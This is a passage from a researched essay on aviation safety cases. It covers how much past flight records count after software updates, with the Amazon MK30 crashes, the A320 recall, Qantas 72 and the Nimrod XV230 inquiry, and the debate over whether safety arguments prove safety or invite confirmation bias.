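Most of these triggers are events people would notice anyway. Practical drift is harder to catch because it has no obvious starting date. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1200*, the rule on safety management, partly addresses this. It requires organisations to routinely challenge their claims, arguments and evidence, to revisit their hazard lists, and to assess changes before making them. It also requires safety performance indicators, but these measure progress towards the organisation's own safety objectives and may be qualitative.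 A squadron could meet its targets for reporting incidents and training staff without measuring how well any barrier in its safety case works. Denney and Pai's method would link the indicators to the safety argument.

The British system allows an operator to give up some safety margin. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, one benefit of a good safety case is that commanders can see what the original argument assumed, so they can knowingly accept more risk for a military gain. The operator in the taxiing example could have made the same trade openly, but it would have had to calculate the new risk, decide whether faster traffic was worth the added risk, and record who made the decision.

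British military guidance on artificial intelligence has recently put more weight on service data. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2024 01* (2024) advised projects that could not show compliance, because standards were lacking or the AI was unpredictable, to gather evidence through rigorous trials, testing and evaluation. The corresponding passage of the Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) adds continuing performance monitoring "for counter-evidence of system Safety". This wording is well chosen because a team looking for counter-evidence will study the few approaches on which the software nearly chose a bad landing site, rather than treat thousands of uneventful flights as confirmation. The 2025 notice is guidance, however, and sets no thresholds or reporting intervals.

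American civil rules cover service monitoring under general safety management requirements. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations requires airlines to collect data on their safety performance and evaluate whether their risk controls still work. A 2024 amendment extends it to charter operators, the category that includes certified drone-delivery companies. Part 5 applies whether or not an aircraft uses AI. It doesn't require a safety case, so a company can comply without identifying which safety claim a worrying trend undermines.

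EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two, with the second planned for 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, companies would have to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment before asking for authorisation, which makes that assessment design-stage evidence. EASA also has a separate concept paper on AI. According to an online essay about it, mefby's *EASA AI concept paper*, the initial analysis also starts a continuous risk assessment that carries on after the system enters service.

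EASA told Halldale that the proposal would at first limit how critical an AI system's function could be, and would prevent safety-related systems from learning continuously. The Military Aviation Authority likewise recommends keeping models fixed after integration, with conventional safety monitors around them. Keeping a model fixed makes its service data easier to use. If a network learned from every flight, four failures in ten operations might describe a version that no longer existed by the time anyone reviewed them.

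## Whether past flights still count after a software change

A failure-free record applies to one version of the software, on one configuration of the aircraft, in one operating domain. Developers of autonomous software change it often, to remove faults, cover new conditions or retrain a network on new images. In its comments on the FAA's criteria for Amazon's delivery drone, EASA noted that tests with many flight hours will limit later changes to the configuration. The FAA replied that the existing rules on changes to a type certificate apply to drones as they do to crewed aircraft. But it was still developing procedures for drones approved through durability and reliability testing, so companies did not yet know how much flight testing they would have to repeat after an update.

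A company that flies three test drones for eight hours a day and releases new software every three months would never finish a 3,000-hour count before the next release. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year, logs 25,000 hours a quarter, which is more than enough to support a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours for every release, but not quite enough for one in 10,000. The fleet would also have to fly the new version over people while collecting this evidence.

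### When aviation credits earlier service

DO-178C lets a company use earlier service as evidence for approval. It calls this product service history, and the company has to show that the history gives as much assurance as the work it replaces. Four conditions matter most:

- The old and new environments are similar. If they differ, the company has to do extra verification for the differences.
- The company controlled the configuration throughout. It knows which version flew each hour, and has analysed the effect of each change.
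- Operators reported problems reliably, and the company can retrieve the reports.
- There are enough relevant hours for the software's assurance level. If an aircraft carried a collision-avoidance function for 5,000 hours but the function was active for only 40, the relevant figure is 40.

Companies have found these conditions very hard to meet. They struggle to measure how well the software performed in the past and to show that the data are relevant to the new use.

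The FAA also attaches conditions to experience with a development process. *AC 20-115D*, the circular that accepts DO-178C, lets companies keep using their older processes only if they have used them for software in a certified product, at a level at least as high as that of the new software. Experience at level C therefore earns no credit towards level A. The FAA may also ask for evidence that the company has resolved any open problem reports about the process.

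### A retrained network

Suppose the supply helicopter has made 10,000 good landings, and its developers then retrain the landing network to recognise sandbags as a marker, which the AACUS software could not do. The developers can meet the formal part of the configuration condition by numbering and storing every version of the network, but they can't meet the part about analysing the change. In ordinary code, an engineer can trace an altered line to the functions that use it. Retraining can alter every parameter in a network, so nobody can identify a part that still behaves as before. The new network may recognise sandbags correctly but also mistake pale rocks for them.

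Problem reporting is also likely to be incomplete, because the log may omit bad choices of site that did no harm. The developers would then compare the new network with a record that makes the old one look better than it was.

Even if the helicopter flies the same routes, the mix of landings changes because it will now land at sites with sandbags, which the old network rejected. The network's count of relevant hours goes back to zero unless the developers can argue that earlier hours still apply. Those hours still count for the engines, radio and flight controls, as long as the new network doesn't use these systems differently, for example by selecting sites that need steeper approaches.

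The developers can recover some of the old evidence by running the new network on sensor data recorded during the 10,000 landings. If they check its choices in 3,000 independent landings against surveyed ground and find no bad ones, they can rule out a bad-choice rate above one in 1,000 at 95% confidence for that mix of sites. This test is valid only if they didn't train the new network on the same recordings, because it could have learned the correct choices from them. Replay also can't show what the new network would have seen if it had steered the helicopter somewhere else, and it covers only approaches that the old network began.

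### If the new version is no worse than the old one

Engineers have long used the failure history of older machines to assess new ones, mostly for mechanical systems. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers how to do this for software when the replacement is thought to be better. The argument requires beliefs about how reliable the old version was and whether the new one is at least as reliable.

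Basic probability gives a lower limit on confidence in the new version. Suppose an assessor has studied the old version's design and flight record, and is 95% sure that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours. She is also 90% sure that the new version is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new version also fails less than once in 10,000 hours. Her doubts of 5% and 10% add up, as they do for a safety monitor, so she can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets this failure rate before it has flown.

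More flying with the old version reduces only the 5%, so this argument can't make her more than 90% sure of the new version, no matter how many hours the old one flies. To be surer than that, she needs either flights with the new software or better evidence about the change.

Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 hours and she wants to be 95% sure that the new version meets it. As in conservative Bayesian inference, she takes the worst case compatible with her beliefs. The 85% sits on a rate of exactly one in 10,000, and the other 15% on a rate just above one in 1,000. After t failure-free hours with the new version, her confidence that it meets the target is

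0.85 exp(−t/10,000) / [0.85 exp(−t/10,000) + 0.15 exp(−t/1,000)]

This reaches 95% after about 1,340 hours, less than half of the 3,000 hours that the 3/r rule requires for a version with no history. The table shows the results for other degrees of belief in the change, using the same record of past flights.

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Confidence before it flies that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours | Clean hours needed to be 95% sure of the one-in-1,000 target | Chance that a version failing once in 1,000 hours gets through them |
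|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 210 | 81% |
| 90% | 85% | 1,340 | 26% |
| 70% | 65% | 2,580 | 8% |

The last column shows what happens if the belief is wrong and the update has introduced a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 hours. A team that was 99% sure of the update would fly for 210 hours and probably see no failure. A less confident team would fly for longer and be more likely to find the fault. A team that was only 60% sure would have to fly slightly more than the 3/r rule requires, so the old record would no longer save any time.

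The assessor must also still believe that the new version is no worse than the old one after seeing the old version's record. A good record can weaken that belief, because the better the old version was, the more a change could degrade it. Suppose she first thought the old version equally likely to be faulty or fault-free. She was certain that the new version would be no worse than a faulty one, but only 80% sure that it would match a fault-free one, so she was 90% sure overall. After a very long failure-free record, she concludes that the old version was almost certainly fault-free, and her confidence that the new one is no worse falls to about 80%.

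Doubts also add up over a series of updates. If each update carries a 2% doubt and a company relies on the original record throughout, ten updates add 20 percentage points of doubt. A company that judged each update only against the previous one could greatly weaken its safety argument in small steps, similar to practical drift among operators. It can prevent this by collecting enough flight evidence on some intermediate versions to give the argument a new starting point.

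The same reasoning applies to what engineers call a "proven in use" argument, where unchanged software moves to a new environment. The second belief is then that the software is no less reliable in the new environment than in the old one. If a company updates the software and moves to a denser city at the same time, it has to justify that belief for both changes.

### Two Amazon drones in four minutes

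In December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for the MK30, the successor to the MK27-2, at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. A drone about 217 feet up cut the power to its six propellers, fell and was destroyed. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), faulty lidar readings made the software treat the drones as already on the ground and switch off the propellers, as it would after a normal landing.

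RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Sources disagree about the weather. According to the Bloomberg story, the update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

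The disagreement affects what the earlier flights could have shown. If rain was involved, a record of mostly dry flights would have been poor evidence even for the old software. If the day was dry, the update caused a failure in conditions the old software had presumably flown in many times. Those flights would have met the requirement for a similar environment but provided no evidence about the new fault.

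A hardware change may also have mattered. Three people familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacks a backup landing sensor that its predecessor had and that might have prevented the crashes. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* reports that Amazon called this account misleading. If the backup sensor had been catching false readings on the older drone, that drone's good record depended partly on equipment the new one didn't carry. A safety case for the MK30 could then use the older drone's flight hours as evidence about false landing signals only if it showed how often the backup had been needed.

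Both drones crashed at a test range, and nobody was hurt. As intended, the test flights exposed the fault before the update reached customers' neighbourhoods. They also showed how quickly a shared fault can affect several aircraft. If Amazon had relied on the old version's record and installed the update across a delivery fleet, more than two drones might have crashed before anyone could stop the flights.

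### The A320 recall

The other two cases show how experienced manufacturers and regulators deal with a flaw that earlier flights did not reveal. Both involve crewed airliners with conventional flight-control software, so they are not evidence about how often autonomous software fails.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the investigators' records, lists a height loss of about 100 feet and minor injuries to 22 people. The crew diverted to Tampa. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator, says the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The BEA thought the dive had probably happened while control was switching from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC)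 to another.

The computers ran a software version called L104. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) presents L104 as a safety improvement meant to reduce the risk of pilots losing control. L104 limited how far pilots could raise the nose in some degraded modes and kept certain automatic protections working after other computers failed. Airbus had good reason to think L104 was better than its predecessor, and it probably was better for those purposes.

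Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), sent to airlines on 28 November, warned that solar flares could affect ELAC computers running L104 software. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus said that earlier software versions on the same type of computer did not have the problem, and told airlines to return affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change.

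Good configuration control made this speed possible. Airlines could identify the software from a part number and replace it in about three hours of work. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft covered by the order might need the change. A drone company that didn't know which version each aircraft carried would have to ground them all.

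Going back to L103+ also restored a version with its own service record on the same kinds of aircraft. Those hours still counted because neither the software nor its use had changed, but the aircraft lost the protections that L104 had added. An autonomous fleet could do the same only if the company had kept the old version ready to install, the aircraft could still run it, and the fleet returned to the operating domain in which that version had flown.

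The cause is not fully settled. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still describes the ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, notes that no burst of solar particles was under way on the day of the incident and describes a cosmic ray as the more likely trigger. Either kind of particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

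Engineers normally protect flight computers against data corruption. Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls working on landing-gear software that kept three copies of critical data and repaired a damaged copy from the other two. He guessed that the developers of L104 had added a new function without protecting its data in this way. In the same exchange, Ladkin wrote that people were surprised because "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong".

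If Daniels is right, L104 was better than L103+ against one hazard and worse against another. An assessor who asked only whether the new version was safer overall could have answered yes and missed the problem. The claim that a new version is no worse has to hold for each hazard for which the old flight record is used as evidence. For a hazard that the developers did not intend the change to affect, the best evidence is an analysis showing that the relevant protections also cover the new code.

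Test flying would probably not have found this flaw. If it caused such an event once in five million flight hours, a 10,000-hour test would have had a 99.8% chance of missing it. Some test hours would also have been more informative than others, because radiation varies with solar activity. SIDC reports that during a solar storm on 11 November 2025, dose rates at airliner altitudes rose to nearly ten times their usual level. If bit flips increase in proportion, an hour in such a storm exposes the software to nearly as many bit flips as ten ordinary hours.

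Engineers can learn more from the bit flips that do no harm. The landing-gear software that Daniels worked on recorded how often it found corrupted data. With such a count for its old version, a company could see how often the protection had been needed, then check whether the new version repaired corrupted data just as reliably. Repairs would be far more common than sudden dives, so the comparison would need far fewer flight hours.

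### Qantas flight 72

A flaw that was there from the start can also go undetected over a long service record. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. By then, airlines had flown aircraft of this design for millions of hours.

According to SIDC, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the event to two causes. One of the aircraft's three air-data units developed a fault and produced brief spikes in its reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. The flight-control software also had a design limitation and failed to filter out certain patterns of spikes. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the computers command the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. The investigators considered a bit flip extremely unlikely.

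Nearly all the fleet's earlier hours were irrelevant to this flaw because the air-data units were working normally. To estimate how well the software handled spikes, an assessor would have had to count the times a unit had produced them, and there may have been very few. If ten million failure-free hours included only five such occasions, the record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the software failing up to 45% of the time when spikes occur.

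An assessor who counts past flights toward a new version because they believe it is no worse than the old one can still miss faults that did not show up in those flights. If Airbus had released an update that left the design limitation in place, the update would have been no worse than the old version and would have failed in the same way.

After the accident, Airbus redesigned the part of the software that processes these readings. The fleet's earlier hours could still support claims about functions the redesign didn't change, but not a claim that the new algorithm rejects spikes. Engineers can test that claim by running the new software on the recorded spikes and on many variations of their size and timing. A few thousand such tests would provide more evidence about this hazard than millions more flight hours with sensors working normally.

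## Whether a safety case proves safety or records reasoning

Engineers use the word "prove" in different senses, and some of the dispute over safety cases comes from confusing them. A logical proof shows that anyone who accepts its premises must accept its conclusion. A statistical demonstration shows that a system with too high a failure rate would probably have failed a test that this one passed. In court, a lawyer proves a case by persuading a judge or jury, who take responsibility for the verdict and may be wrong.

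The safety case for the supply helicopter might combine proof, statistics and judgement. A theorem prover could show that the command to climb away always overrides the command to land. After 3,000 landings without a bad choice of site, a statistician could rule out a rate of bad choices above one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A senior officer would then weigh both results, along with hazard analyses, training records and expert opinion, and sign a statement that the risk is tolerable. The proof is certain but doesn't cover whether the helicopter recognises a bad site. The statistical result covers only the kinds of site in the record. Only the officer's judgement covers the whole claim.

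### Holding a safety case to the standard of logic

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, uses deductive proof as the benchmark for safety arguments, although he does not expect a real case to reach it. To guarantee safety, engineers would have to list every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. Those lists may be infinite, and engineers have limited resources. Bloomfield and Rushby later developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers make each step of the reasoning deductive where they can and state the doubts that remain.

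Rushby favors logic because it separates the reasoning from the subject matter. If A implies B, and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B are about. A logician who knows nothing about helicopters can therefore check the steps while pilots and engineers check the premises. Many pioneers of safety cases drew instead on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied arguments in fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby thinks this influence was unfortunate, because Toulmin's approach doesn't keep the reasoning separate from the subject matter.

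Deductive steps also help after an accident. If every step is valid and the helicopter still lands on a person, at least one premise was false, and investigators can look for it. If the steps are only plausible, the accident may have happened even though every premise was true.

To prove safety in this sense, a safety case needs an exact claim, valid steps of reasoning, and evidence that settles its lowest-level claims.

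Exactness is hard to achieve when several teams write a safety case. Suppose one team shows that the helicopter lands only on "fit" sites, meaning sites that are large and level enough. Another team relies on this result but takes "fit" to mean that nobody is standing nearby. Both parts may be correct, but together they don't show that landings are safe. Rushby criticises the two most common ways of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Argument-Evidence, for leaving the meaning of some elements undefined. He wants authors to state the assumptions behind a claim where they define it, and to check those assumptions wherever somebody uses the claim.

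He also wants a rule that each claim may rely only on claims that come before it, which would prevent circular arguments. Without this rule, one team might show that the monitor catches navigation errors by assuming that the position estimate is sound, while another shows that the position estimate is sound by assuming that the monitor works. Each argument looks complete on its own, but each depends on the other's conclusion.

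The objection to the second requirement is that most steps in a safety case are inductive, meaning the premises strongly support the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Rushby gives the example of an argument that a system is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. The conclusion that the system is safe follows only if it has no other modes. Adding this as a premise makes the step deductive. The doubt about other modes remains, but a reviewer can now see it and ask for evidence.

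However, a long argument can be valid and rest on premises that each seem almost certain, yet still deserve only moderate confidence, because small doubts accumulate. Suppose a conclusion depends on 200 premises, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being false. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one premise is false is about 18%.

Evidence rarely settles the lowest claims completely either. A test covers a sample of conditions, and a proof is only as good as its specification, as the Swift's proofs showed. Engineers can strengthen weak support with what Rushby calls confidence claims. His example is the part of DO-178C on reviewing software requirements, which he takes to be meant to show that these requirements match those of the whole system. Two kinds of objective address this directly, by checking that nothing is missing or wrong and that nothing is superfluous.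 Five others support it indirectly, including one that the requirements be verifiable. A verifiable requirement can still be wrong, but reviewers are more likely to notice the error.

### The list of hazards

The hardest premise to defend is that the hazard list is complete. Engineers can sometimes show that an aircraft is protected against every hazard on a list. But the aircraft is shown to be safe only if the list contains every hazard that matters, and no finite search can establish this.

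Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a decision to fly doesn't require certainty. Under Assurance 2.0, engineers should search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument, until no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. They may accept some known risks if the risks are small enough and recorded. This resembles proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal court, where a jury can convict without excluding every conceivable alternative.

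The reply makes the demand achievable, but it changes what the finished case shows. People disagree about which doubts are credible, and a team that has thought of no further doubts may have searched badly. Rushby asks for reasons that are as credible as possible and also "retrospectively true", but a reviewer can assess only their credibility at the time of approval. An honest and thorough team could satisfy the standard with an aircraft that later crashes from a cause nobody considered. The team would then have shown that its investigation was good enough to justify the decision, which is a weaker claim than that the aircraft was safe.

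### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Much of the support for the opposing view, that a safety case only records why people believe in a system, comes from one accident. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The report's executive summary is available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

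British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the Nimrod's, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed it in 2005 with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, put the time at nearly four years and the cost at more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave thought that if the three organisations had done the work with proper skill and care, they would have found the danger and prevented the loss. The Military Aviation Authority sets out several of the errors:

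| Claim in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither detection nor suppression |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout flights for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none |
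| Leaks from a fuel coupling would occur once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

People who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of these. But according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

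The review found that a widespread assumption had undermined the safety case from the start. The people involved believed that the Nimrod was "'safe anyway' (because it had successfully flown for 30 years)". They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they thought they already knew, and put less effort into looking for hazards.

The flying record was weaker evidence than they assumed. The manufacturers had introduced the relevant design flaws in three steps: the original duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning pack that used it in about 1979, and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. When work on the safety case began in 2001, the aircraft had flown with all three for about 12 years. Most of that flying probably also provided little evidence about the fatal hazard, which needed overflowing fuel and a hot duct at the same time. Even half a million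 relevant hours without such a fire would have ruled out only rates above about one fire per 167,000 hours.

The same years of flying had also produced warnings. Service personnel had seen the refuelling valve expel fuel, and knew that fuel running back along the fuselage could get inside again. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, criticises managers for not monitoring trends in fuel leaks. It also describes a 1998 report in which an airworthiness team warned of staff shortages and falling experience. Ministry staff dismissed these warnings as "emotive comment" from the crew room. People counted the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety and gave the leaks much less weight.

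### Leveson's case against safety arguments

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believes that such failures are built into the method. She argues that people who write a safety case set out to show that the system is safe, which makes them prone to confirmation bias. They tend to notice evidence that supports their goal and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Reviewers then read an argument and evidence that the writers have already selected. An accepted safety case therefore shows that somebody argued persuasively. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson writes that people can always build an argument for safety and find evidence to support it, even if the system is dangerous.

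She developed the criticism at length in a working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers debated it in *NYTimes*, a 2014 thread on a system safety mailing list. According to a summary of the paper posted there, reviewers have the same bias as authors, and regulators can't realistically have the expertise to judge a new argument for every system. The summary recommends prescriptive rules based on what has gone wrong before.

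Leveson also wants engineers to look for ways a system could cause harm, rather than reasons to think it won't. In her method, STPA, engineers model who or what controls each part of the system, then search the model for commands that would be dangerous if given wrongly, late or not at all. She reports that an STPA study of an American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of them, every component worked as intended. The result comes from the method's inventor and doesn't measure how many accidents the method prevented, but it does support her point that engineers find more problems when they look for them.

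The Nimrod fits this part of Leveson's argument well. If the valve overflowed, as Haddon-Cave thought most likely, both the valve and the duct worked as designed, and the danger came from putting them so close together. Haddon-Cave also criticized safety cases for arguing that an aircraft is safe instead of examining why it might not be. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how closely Leveson's criticisms match his.

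Leveson goes further than the review, however, when she writes that the investigation placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. In the review's summary, Haddon-Cave blames design flaws, budget cuts, three organisations and several named posts within them. He treats the safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and says its authors wasted that opportunity. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep safety cases, and in 2017 he called them invaluable.

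Confirmation bias also explains only some of what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that destroyed XV230, and the review found that the company deliberately did not disclose this at handover meetings. The Ministry's project team later classified the fatal hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports, so a selective argument in them could not have misled it. Preventing these failures would require honesty and diligence more than a different method.

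Leveson also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, Wilkinson calls this a bold statement. Comparing industries can't show whether safety cases reduce accidents, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any regulations, and governments often introduce safety cases in response to a disaster.

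Her preference for prescriptive rules is more convincing for the Nimrod than for autonomous software. After XV230, anyone could write a rule that a bay containing a hot duct and a possible fuel source must have fire detection, and an inspector could check it in minutes. Nobody has enough experience to write similar rules for software that chooses landing sites. Rushby accepts that rules based on past accidents work well when people apply them diligently, but they don't cover new kinds of failure.

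### Independent reviewers and better practice

In *NYTimes* (2014), Ladkin answered Leveson by asking why confirmation bias, if it is such a problem, doesn't affect civil aviation's designated engineering representatives, engineers whom the FAA authorises to approve technical work on its behalf. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment in civil aviation and under a safety-case regime, and saw no systematic difference between the assessors. This counts against the idea that safety cases make bias worse. It is weaker evidence that the assessors are unbiased, since both groups could share the same bias.

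That contributor did think that rules can encourage bias, and gave the example of how IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, treats service records. The standard allows companies to reuse software that is "proven in use", and the contributor considered its requirements for this weak. If a standard accepts a limited service record, assessors have little reason to ask what the record leaves out.

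A summary of the mailing-list debate in *NYTimes* suggests that participants agreed that safety cases are no substitute for competent review and increase the need for adversarial review, in which somebody tries to defeat the argument. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but this independence achieved nothing because the adviser did not do the work. Drawing on Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, the Military Aviation Authority says that organisations readily accept that writing a case takes skill but often overlook the skill needed to attack one.

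To improve practice, Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, in plain language and in proportion to the risk, with operators and maintainers helping to write them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to draw attention to managing risk. Following Kelly and his colleague John McDermid, he also wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. This would discourage authors from starting from the conclusion that the system is safe, because they would have to list the risks before claiming to control them, but the list could still omit hazards.

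Recommendations alone may not improve practice. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen's inquiry, which began reporting in 2001, heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote them, and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what actually happened. The Nimrod's safety case, begun that same year, repeated most of these faults.

Britain has followed only some of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. It kept the name "safety case", which he wanted to change. He also wanted the regulator to own each aircraft's case, but under the current rule the person answerable for the risk owns it while the aircraft is in service. The current arrangement seems better for independent review, because a regulator that owned the case would have to judge its own work.

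### Recording doubts as well as reasons

If people writing safety cases collect only favourable evidence, they could also be required to record the reasons for doubt and what they did about each. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence at a greater height would be a defeater, a reason to doubt that claim. They report that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, often without explaining why they dismissed one. In *I came, I saw, I certified*, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) found that researchers are similarly inconsistent about terms, using "doubts", "defeaters" and "uncertainties" without establishing how they differ.

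Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for a good record. Their proposed card records who raised a doubt, what prompted it, and the system version and conditions it applies to. It also gives the reasons for accepting or rejecting the doubt, the remedy, the remaining risk, and the events that should prompt a review. Several of these details would help with flight evidence. For example, if a team dismissed a doubt because of 5,000 good flights, it could see after a software update that the dismissal had depended on the old version.

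So far Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to two example systems, and user studies are still to come. The examples show that engineers can fill in the cards, but not that teams who use them find more faults or have fewer accidents. A team could also fill a case with doubts that are easy to answer. Gohar and colleagues recognise this, and hope that a written rationale for each doubt will make it easier to spot.

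The Nimrod shows that the cards would depend on someone asking the people who operate the aircraft. The claim that the duct was hot only during engine start had an obvious defeater, which was that crews might use it in flight. Almost anyone who operated the air conditioning could have raised this, but a blank card would not have helped unless somebody had taken it to RAF Kinloss and asked.

Two teams that search for defeaters separately can also roughly estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one finds 20 and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so its 15 may be about half of all the defeaters, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so perhaps five remain. The true number is probably higher, because a defeater that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too. The teams can therefore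 use the estimate to detect a poor search, but not to show that a search is complete.

### Whether safety cases work

The disagreement would be easier to settle if someone had shown that projects with safety cases have fewer accidents than similar projects without them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety-case methods themselves, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of benefit. They cite a 2017 NASA-funded report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, on what it means for a safety case to "work", for the benefits that proponents claim. A list of claimed benefits can help researchers decide what to measure, but it can't replace the measurements. Habli and colleagues take the risk of confirmation bias seriously but reject some other objections, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

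They also note that the same question applies to any safety activity. This is a fair defence against critics who demand more evidence from safety cases than from the alternatives. But it doesn't show that safety cases are worth the effort, which can be large. Sivakumar and colleagues mention a preliminary safety case for tracking aircraft on airport surfaces that ran to 200 pages.

Controlled studies of safety cases are difficult because accidents are rare and every project differs. Researchers can more easily test whether people find errors planted in an argument. According to earlier research cited by Hobbs (2015) in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that little was known even about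 how safety experts viewed the benefits and difficulties of assurance cases. Outsiders also have few complete examples to examine. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that researchers who propose safety cases for machine learning seldom publish a whole one.

Civil aviation has the best accident record in the field, and it relies mostly on standards. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements. This record seems to support Leveson's preference for rules, but Rushby says DO-178C works because a sound argument lies behind it, even though the committee that wrote the standard never wrote that argument down. Michael Holloway of NASA has reconstructed one. If Rushby is right, a written argument matters most when a new system is unlike those the committee chose its rules for.

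His exception for faulty requirements is important for autonomous aircraft. Leveson also holds that software accidents usually come from flawed requirements. The AACUS software, for example, was following its requirements when it chose a landing spot too close to people.

### Numbers for confidence in an argument

Some researchers have tried to make the judgement less subjective by calculating confidence in a whole safety case from confidence in its parts, as the Swift's developers did for one claim. Graydon and Holloway examined such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. The methods' inventors had usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison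 with past projects. Graydon and Holloway also found counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible answers.

For example, suppose a method averages the confidence in ten claims, all of which must be true for the aircraft to be safe. If nine have a confidence of 0.99 and the last is certainly false, the average is 0.89, even though the aircraft is certainly not safe. In the Nimrod's case, each hazard that BAE Systems had closed would have raised the average, even though the fatal one was still open.

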